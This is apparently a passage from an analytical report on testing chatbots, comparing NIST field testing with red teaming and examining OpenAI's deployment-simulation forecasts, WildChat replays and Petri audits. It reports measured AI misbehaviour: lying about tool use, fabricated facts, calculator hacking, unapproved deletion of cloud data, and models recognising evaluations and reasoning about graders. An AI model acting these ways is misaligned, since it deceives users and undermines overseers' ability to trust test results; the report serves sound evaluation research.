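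Out-of-date information scored higher in field testing than in red teaming for two of the three applications. This may be because people with a real interest in a series or a recipe ask for details that a red teamer wouldn't need. Ordinary use would then be revealing a fault that attackers tend to overlook, but the difference could also be noise.

The largest gap, for low-value information, is probably the least trustworthy. Three applications with different tasks all scored 4.69 with red teamers and 7.41 or 7.42 with field testers. This uniformity suggests that the numbers came from something in the scoring rather than from the applications. The annotators also made only 65 annotations in the category that includes this question.

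Field testers may have missed some of the television application's mistakes. Their questionnaire score for whether it had revealed spoilers was 0, the lowest possible, but annotators gave the same group's dialogues 3.26 for guardrail violations. Someone who hasn't watched the later episodes may not recognise a spoiler, just as the tenant didn't recognise a wrong notice period. However, the annotators also counted harmless information that the application had withheld, so the two scores don't measure exactly the same thing.

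### Differences that the pilot can't explain

The pilot gave both groups the same applications, but the groups differed in several other ways. Red teamers had volunteered for a contest, and many may have had relevant expertise. Schwartz and colleagues planned for NIST to choose the television series, diets and travel requirements for red teamers, while field testers would supply their own. Red teamers also had a reason to keep trying, whereas field testers could stop once they had what they needed. Any of these differences could have affected the scores, and the published results don't isolate the effect of telling one group to attack.

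An experiment could isolate that effect by recruiting one pool of people, giving them all the same series and the same amount of time, and randomly assigning each person to attack or to ask ordinary questions. Feffer and colleagues' experiment on instructions had similar controls but no group of ordinary users.

The scores also measure how the applications performed, not how closely the two groups' conversations matched. Even if both groups asked nearly identical questions about allergies, the applications' scores could differ because the red teamers persisted. NIST planned to release anonymised dialogues publicly after each series of evaluations, according to its *ARIA Design Document*. Researchers could use these dialogues to calculate how many of the field testers' intents the red teamers had tried on the same application, as Xiao and colleagues did for the teachers. They could also see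 what people asked about in the free sessions, which may be the closest the pilot came to spontaneous use.

Field testers still differ from spontaneous users. They knew NIST was recording them, and they planned a meal because NIST had asked them to. Someone using a chatbot at home may be hungry, ill or in a hurry, and may move on to a subject that no scenario includes. In a later version of the plan, NIST describes field testing as regular use in "pseudo-real world conditions". The text-only interface also excluded some ordinary behaviour, such as photographing the contents of a fridge.

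NIST has continued to develop the approach, and in September 2026 it published a manual for organisations that want to plan evaluations of this kind. Larger groups of testers would make the scores more precise, and Schwartz and colleagues expected that future field tests might involve several thousand people. Those people would still need a reason to behave as real users do.

### Who tests and what they want

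The teachers covered most ordinary use and missed most adversarial use, while NIST's red teamers were told only to attack. Which uses testers miss therefore depends on who they are and what they are trying to achieve. A teacher who has spent an evening building a tutor wants to see it teach, and a contestant who scores points for spoilers has little reason to check whether a plot summary is up to date.

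Using both field testers and red teamers would narrow the gap, but they might still have missed the problem with the teachers' chatbots. Students had homework to hand in, so they had a reason to demand answers. A field tester with no homework would have less reason to ask, and a red teamer might look for offensive replies and never think to ask a tutor to solve an equation.

Xiao and colleagues propose taking the categories of attack from earlier students' conversations and holding at least one test conversation for each. Their five categories would require only five conversations per chatbot, but one attempt at each may not be enough. If a chatbot tutor gives away the answer one time in five, a single test has an 80% chance of missing the fault, and ten independent tests would still miss it about 11% of the time. The method also needs a record of what earlier users did, which the first teacher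 to release a new kind of chatbot won't have.

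## Predicting deployed behaviour from real conversations

A developer whose chatbot already has many users can replay the openings of real conversations with its next model instead of recruiting field testers. This method is called deployment simulation. Williams and colleagues used it at OpenAI to forecast how often GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 would misbehave in ChatGPT, then compared the forecasts with how the released models behaved.

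The openings come from recent traffic, so ordinary use is about as common in the test as in deployment, and the developer doesn't need to reweight the results.

### From old conversations to a forecast

The method has five steps:

1. The developer takes a random sample of users' messages from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps each conversation up to and including the sampled message and discards the rest.
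2. The new model writes the next reply, running on software that resembles the released product as closely as possible.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. The developer fixes a grading prompt for each kind of misbehaviour, and another model uses it to grade the replies. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, the developer applies the same grading prompts to real conversations with the new model and compares the results with the forecast.

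Suppose a carer asked GPT-5.2 for the highest safe dose of a painkiller, got an answer, and then asked whether she could double the dose at night. The replay keeps both her questions and GPT-5.2's first answer, and GPT-5.4 answers the second question. The replay discards anything she wrote afterwards, because she was responding to GPT-5.2's second answer.

Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involved forbidden content or sensitive conversations, such as harassment, help with violent crime and encouragement of emotional dependence. Most of the others were kinds of misaligned behaviour, in which a model acts against the wishes of its users or developer, for example by inventing the result of a web search. GPT-5 Thinking graded the final reply in each conversation.

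OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the research, reports that the median forecast across the three releases was off by a factor of 1.5. This factor is the larger of the forecast and actual rates divided by the smaller, so if 10 replies in 100,000 are bad, forecasts of 15 and 6.7 are both off by 1.5. This is good accuracy for such rare events, but a developer also needs to know whether a simpler method would have done as well.

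### Challenging Prompts

OpenAI already had a test built from real conversations, called Challenging Prompts. It consists of ChatGPT conversations that OpenAI selected because earlier models had responded badly, and its results appear in system cards, the safety reports that OpenAI publishes with new models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) warns that error rates on these prompts do not represent average traffic. For example, GPT-5.4 gave an unsafe reply to 21% of the harassment prompts, more than 300 times the rate in deployment, where graders flagged 0.063% of its replies for harassment.

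Users wrote these prompts for their own reasons, not as red-team attacks. But selecting for failure has a similar effect to attacking on purpose, because both overrepresent conversations in which a model does badly.

Williams and colleagues used the prompts to forecast deployment rates in nine categories of forbidden content. For each category, they compared three earlier models' failure rates on the prompts (x) with the same models' failure rates in deployment (q), and fitted a line:

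log q = α·log x + β

They then put GPT-5.4's result on the prompts into the equation. Three points are very few for estimating a line, and a result of zero can make the prediction badly wrong. GPT-5.4 failed on none of the prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, so the line predicted only 0.7 bad replies per 100,000, while the actual rate was 11.4.

A set of earlier models' failures is good for checking whether a new model repeats them. But if the new model fails in conversations that earlier models handled well, the set may contain nothing similar.

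### Forecasting the direction of change

The researchers first tested whether each method could predict if a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common. Three releases and nine categories gave 27 comparable cases. In 13 of these, the actual rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13 (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in seven (54%). For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right eight times and Challenging Prompts nine times, so neither was much better than chance.

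The difference between the simulation's 92% and Challenging Prompts' 54% comes from five cases. Three concerned extremism, where none of the models had failed on a Challenging Prompt, so that method predicted no change each time, which the researchers counted as wrong. The other two concerned violent wrongdoing. Without the extremism cases, the simulation would have been right in nine of ten cases and Challenging Prompts in seven.

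Some of the changes were also very small in absolute terms. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the rate of extremism fell from 2.0 to 0.8 per 100,000 replies, or from roughly four flagged replies to two in the 200,000 or so conversations sampled for each model. The results still favour the simulation, but the evidence is weaker than it looks from the percentages alone.

Nine of the 13 cases behind the 92% come from the two earlier releases, which Williams and colleagues analysed retrospectively, but in a forum announcement they attribute the figure to their GPT-5.4 study.

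### Forecasting the rates for GPT-5.4

The next test was whether the simulation could predict how common each kind of misbehaviour would be. The table gives GPT-5.4's actual rates and three forecasts for some categories, all per 100,000 replies. The "no change" forecast is the rate measured for GPT-5.2.

| Category | Actual | Simulation | No change | Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 110.2 | 92.1 | 88.7 | 53.9 |
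| Harassment | 63.4 | 36.5 | 56.0 | 47.6 |
| Hate | 39.0 | 25.1 | 17.9 | 18.6 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 11.4 | 12.0 | 13.3 | 0.7 |
| Extremism | 4.6 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 322.3 | 127.2 | 267.7 | |
| Lying about tools | 206.8 | 198.2 | 65.0 | |
| Calculator hacking | 35.2 | 1.7 | 11.0 | |

The simulation beat Challenging Prompts in six of the nine categories where both made a forecast. It beat the assumption of no change in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse.

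For the average, Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how improbable it made the actual result. If graders flagged K of N replies and the forecast rate was p, the score was:

−[K·ln p + (N − K)·ln(1 − p)] / N

Lower scores are better. An error of a given factor adds about 100 times as much to the score for a behaviour that occurs 300 times in 100,000 replies as for one that occurs three times, so a few common behaviours can largely determine the average. The simulation lost most on fabricated facts, which are statements a model presents as true although its private reasoning indicates otherwise. It gained almost as much on lying about tools, and calculator hacking accounted for most of its remaining deficit.

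Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better when rates changed substantially. It beat the no-change forecast in eight of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only three of the other nine. But a developer doesn't know in advance which rates will change. Counting only the categories that changed also puts the no-change forecast at a disadvantage, since by definition it is wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in each.

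Still, a no-change forecast can never predict that something will get worse. The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would roughly triple, and a developer might reasonably accept a slightly worse average score to get that warning.

### Changes to the forecast

The researchers registered their forecasts publicly on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, they corrected two errors in the figures they were comparing the simulation with, and both corrections made the simulation look worse.

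The table shows p-values from one-sided tests of whether the simulation's average score was better than each alternative's. A small value means chance alone would rarely produce so large an advantage.

| Version | Against no change | Against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, before seeing outcomes | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

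The only forecasts made before release showed no reliable advantage over either alternative. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the final result against Challenging Prompts is not confirmatory, although its p-value is below the usual threshold of 0.05. The later versions may be a better guide to how the method works now, because the simulation had improved. However, no successful forecast of GPT-5.4 in the study was complete before people started using the model.

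### The 21-fold miss

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. This first appeared with GPT-5.1. For GPT-5.4, the simulation forecast that the rate would fall from 11.0 to 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but it rose to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

To find the cause of such errors, the researchers also ran GPT-5.4 on openings from its own deployment. The model and the mix of conversations were the same as in real use, so any difference between these replies and the real ones had to come mainly from the simulated software. The researchers then compared these replies with GPT-5.4's replies to openings from GPT-5.2's deployment, which isolated the effect of changes in what users wrote.

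Most of the largest errors came from the software. If it had matched ChatGPT perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. This is encouraging because a developer can improve its software more easily than it can predict what users will write. But the comparison covers successive versions of one product over a few months, and Williams and colleagues warn that it does not show how well the method would work after a sudden change in what a model can do.

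They also found that the typical rate varied more within one model's deployment than between one model and the next, partly because OpenAI kept updating ChatGPT's instructions. They had sampled openings from a long period and now think sampling from the most recent weeks might have worked better.

By July 2026, OpenAI had made the method a regular part of its system cards. When it simulated GPT-5.5 on GPT-5.5's own traffic, the median error was 1.2-fold for forbidden content and 1.5-fold for misaligned behaviour. However, OpenAI reports that it could not carry out the fifth step, checking the forecasts it had made for GPT-5.5, because the simulation had changed too much since the model's release.

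In the same card, OpenAI predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce about 40% more forbidden sexual content than GPT-5.5 and about 40% fewer bad replies about mental health, with little change overall. OpenAI treated a difference as significant if chance would produce it less than 10% of the time, and did not correct for making many comparisons. At that threshold, ten categories with no real change would produce about one false alarm on average.

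### Whether models can recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with users, which would make the results too favourable. This recognition is called evaluation awareness. To measure it, Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete conversations in which another copy of GPT-5.2 had written the replies, and asked whether each was a test or real use.

OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of simulated conversations and 5.38% of real production conversations as tests, so by this measure a replayed conversation is about as convincing as a real one. By contrast, the model labelled between 98.9% and 100% of each group of traditional evaluations as tests.

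The researchers also checked the model's private reasoning for metagaming, which is reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor it. They found it in about 62% to 76% of samples from tests of misaligned behaviour and in 0.12% of real traffic. The model explicitly reasoned that it was in an alignment evaluation in 1.2% to 26.8% of the test samples and in 0.018% of real traffic.

The traditional evaluations tested for scheming (secretly pursuing other goals), reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), or ability in programming and question answering. None consisted of chats by human red-teamers. Many were easy to recognise as tests from their format, such as an exam-style question or a request to produce a file with a particular name. A red-teamer's conversation about a novelist and a burglar has no such format, so it might be much harder for a model to recognise as a test.

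A red-team dialogue could also be easier to identify as a test than an average conversation. Most of the real conversations that GPT-5.2 mistook for tests involved schoolwork or users informally trying out the model, which is similar to what a red-teamer does. The 98.9% figure therefore can't be applied to human red teaming. Researchers would have to run the detector on red-team dialogues to find out how often it identifies them as tests.

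Recognising a test also doesn't necessarily change behaviour. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model's internal representations largely distinguish evaluations from real use, but that this awareness has so far had only modest effects on its behaviour. Anthropic found that Mythos 5's evaluation awareness was significant and not always verbalised. Searching a model's written reasoning would miss unverbalised awareness, in simulated traffic as well as in traditional tests.

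### Replaying WildChat

Outside researchers can't sample ChatGPT's traffic, but they can replay conversations from WildChat, a public log of chatbot use. Williams and colleagues tested how much accuracy researchers would lose by doing this. They took 100,000 random WildChat conversations, had each of three models write a new final reply, and compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in ChatGPT. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used recent ChatGPT conversations.

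There were good reasons to expect worse predictions from WildChat. Its conversations were two to three years old, about 67% of those replayed had no more than two user messages, and in 3% the user had only said hello.

The figures on message counts and greetings come from a separate analysis by Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, a blog post by two of the same researchers. It covers two more models, o3 and GPT-5, so its results differ from those in the paper:

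| | Williams and colleagues | Sheahan and Carroll |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 3 | 5 |
| Error across all categories | 2.44-fold on average | Under about 11-fold for 95% of forecasts |
| Error for misaligned behaviour, grader sees the reasoning | 2.5-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Error for misaligned behaviour, reasoning hidden | 3.1-fold | 4.0-fold |
| Comparing models | Right for 63.9% of pairs | Average rank correlation of 0.57 |

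The rows on hidden reasoning matter because outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning. In Sheahan and Carroll's paper, forecasts made without it were less accurate, though the difference was not statistically significant. Accuracy fell most for concealed uncertainty, where a model presents a guess as a firm answer. A grader that can't see the model's doubt is much less likely to notice that the model hid it.

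Because the estimates are off by a factor of 2.44 on average, an auditor could probably use them to tell a behaviour that occurs 100 times in 100,000 replies from one that occurs five times, but not one that occurs 15 times from one that occurs ten times. A method that identifies the safer of two models 63.9% of the time is better than chance but would be a poor basis for choosing between them.

WildChat consists of conversations with older OpenAI models, and the researchers checked it only against ChatGPT, so it may be less representative of traffic to another company's chatbot. Hicke and Tomlinson found automated prompts in the newer version of WildChat, so replaying that version might not improve the forecasts.

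### Errors for tool use

WildChat's users could only type messages, but many recent failures involve tools. Sheahan and Carroll identified six behaviours as most closely tied to tools and longer tasks, including calculator hacking and false claims of having finished a job. They report that forecast errors for these six were about 37 times as large as for the other categories.

The figure of 37 is hard to reconcile with the average error of 3.6-fold for misaligned behaviour, since the same six categories are among the eight in that group. No error can be less than one, so if the eight averaged 3.6, the six could not average more than about 4.5. The two figures must therefore use different kinds of average, and a few forecasts very close to zero could have inflated the larger one. Sheahan and Carroll also report a significant difference using a score that allows for rare events. WildChat is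 probably worse for tool use, but 37 is not a reliable measure of how much worse.

WildChat did predict at least one such behaviour, calculator hacking. GPT-5.1 did this about as often when it replayed the old conversations as it did in ChatGPT, although the models originally in those conversations had never done it.

Replaying a conversation that involves tools is difficult even for a company with its own logs. If a user asked a model to tidy a folder, the folder may have changed since, and an unreleased model with access to the live version might delete something important. Williams and colleagues avoided these problems by having another model make up the tools' responses. That model had access to the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, records of earlier tool responses, and read-only versions of online services.

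The test used about 120,000 programming tasks that OpenAI staff had given to Codex. A judge, also a language model, saw a real and a simulated continuation of each task and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% when it had all of them. A judge that couldn't tell the difference would pick the simulated one 50% of the time. In a similar test for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI reports a less convincing 42%.

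The GPT-5.6 simulation predicted that seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting data from cloud storage without approval, would be more common with the new model. OpenAI found an increase of similar size when it monitored its staff's use of the model. This is useful confirmation, though some of the openings replayed in the simulation came from conversations with an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol itself. *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, by the analyst firm Futurum Group, describes a later simulation with more than 54,000 Codex tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra had about half as many high-severity flags as GPT-5.6 Sol.

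The tasks came from OpenAI's employees, who are unlikely to use a programming tool the way its customers do. OpenAI describes the results as a signal about internal risk, not a direct measure of safety outside the company.

### Agreement with a synthetic test

The results so far suggest that tests work best when they resemble real use, but one of Sheahan and Carroll's findings complicates this. They gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each reply contained anything misaligned, without giving it a list of what to look for. They then compared the resulting ranking of the models with published results from Petri, an Anthropic auditing tool that generates synthetic conversations designed to bring out serious misbehaviour, such as deception or resistance to oversight.

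Eleven models appeared in both sets of results, one from artificial conversations about extreme situations and the other from old, mostly brief and ordinary conversations. The two rankings were almost identical, with a Spearman's ρ of 0.973 and 53 of the 55 possible pairs of models in the same order.

Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations but don't know which is right. A model's replies to ordinary prompts may reflect a general tendency to behave safely that also governs what it does when the stakes are high. Alternatively, Petri's overall scores may depend largely on common faults, such as invented facts or poor judgement about when to refuse. Both tests would then measure general quality, and readers could learn little about rare and serious misbehaviour from either ranking.

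Release dates may also explain part of the agreement. If newer models do better on most tests, any two tests will tend to rank old and new models in the same order. Comparing models released at about the same time would show how much agreement remains.

Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that the judge, an OpenAI model, may have favoured other OpenAI models. They repeated the ranking with o3 as the judge and got almost the same order (ρ = 0.971). But o3 is also an OpenAI model, so this doesn't rule out a shared preference.

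Petri could not replace real conversations for a developer who wants to know how often something happens, even if both ranked the models identically. Two tests can put 11 models in the same order while failures turn up 100 times as often in one as in the other.

### One reply at a time

A replay ends after one new reply, so it can't show how the user would have reacted. Williams and colleagues report that simulating further turns did not noticeably improve their forecasts in preliminary experiments. That may be true for average rates, since most conversations are short. But later turns could matter more in some conversations, because an attacker who is refused will try something else, and a person in distress may become more attached to a chatbot with every sympathetic reply.

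The random sample includes messages from late in long conversations, so a replay can begin after an hour of argument. But the user was responding to the previous model throughout that hour. If the new model has a different weakness, nobody will yet have found the messages that exploit it.

To continue a replay, the developer would need a program to play the user. In *Controllable User Simulation* (2026), real conversations from WildChat averaged 4.31 turns, with about 113 words per turn. When language models played users with a given personality and goal, the conversations averaged 7.85 turns, with 75 words per turn. A simulator instructed to match the real length came closer, at 4.45 turns and 92 words per turn, but simulated users also differ from real ones in other ways.

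OpenAI uses simulated users in separate tests on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, and grades every reply in the conversation. Its GPT-5.6 card explains that these tests are deliberately difficult and don't represent average traffic. They can reveal harm that builds up over a long exchange, but not how common it is.

### Rare harms

Even a very large sample will miss the rarest failures. OpenAI puts the practical limit of detection in its experiments at about one case in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would have less than a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. Developers still can't ignore such a failure, because a single case could be catastrophic.

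Williams and colleagues suggest that future simulations could include more of the openings that are likely to cause trouble, then correct for this when calculating the rate. This would help only if past conversations contain such openings. They may contain few if a new model can help with a crime that no previous model could, because few users would have kept asking for something that didn't work.

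For this reason, OpenAI presents the method as a complement to red teaming. Its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, published in September 2026, still reports how the model responded to challenging production requests and to attacks by human red-teamers.

The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour has a similar limit. The researchers concluded that no new kind occurred in more than about 0.003% of GPT-5.4's replies, but this assumes that the audit would detect anything that appeared at least ten times in 700,000 conversations. Their evidence is that the audit would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, but that behaviour was relatively common, and they already knew about it when they ran this check.

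### Model graders and missing categories

The same graders produce the forecast and check it after release, so a forecast can match the rate measured later even when the graders are wrong. If a grader mistakenly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 as extremist, that alone would add 10 cases per 100,000 replies, more than twice the rate measured for GPT-5.4. The error would appear in both the forecast and the later measurement, so the two could agree almost perfectly while most of the reported cases were false alarms.

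OpenAI found a problem of this kind in its Challenging Prompts. The share of hate prompts with an unsafe reply appeared to rise from 5.7% for GPT-5.4 to 13.2% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI investigated and found that requests to translate hateful text caused the new score. Its rules allow such translations. A company may not investigate as carefully when an error makes its new model look better.

Williams and colleagues used graders that OpenAI had previously validated, and they state that the rates describe what the graders flagged. For misaligned behaviour, the graders also depend on a model's private reasoning, so the measured rates could fall if future models reveal less in that reasoning, even if their behaviour doesn't improve.

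A simulation also measures only what its categories include. This one would have excluded the tenant's conversation about his rental contract because it had a file attached. Even if he had pasted the contract into the message box, none of the 20 categories would clearly have covered the wrong answer. The category for fabricated facts requires a model's reasoning to indicate that a statement is false, and the reasoning of a chatbot that overlooked page nine would not have indicated this. GPT-5.4 could therefore have repeated the mistake in the replay without adding anything to the forecast.

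A gap in grading is easier to fix than a gap in the conversations themselves. A developer could add a grader that checks answers against any document in the conversation and run it on replies already collected. A red team that had never asked about contracts would first have to collect conversations about them.

### Checks by outsiders

OpenAI supplied the models, the conversations, the graders and the analysis. The researchers registered their forecasts publicly, which limits how much they could adjust them afterwards. They also deserve credit for reporting the 21-fold miss and the failure to beat the no-change forecast. But outsiders can't check the measured rates, because the conversations are private.

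No one appears to have independently replicated the study, and no other developer appears to have published forecasts from replayed conversations together with the rates it later observed. Outside researchers could repeat the WildChat replay with OpenAI's models, but they could compare their results only with OpenAI's figures. Sheahan and Carroll ask other developers to test public logs against their own traffic, which would at least show whether WildChat predicts the behaviour of chatbots that OpenAI didn't build.
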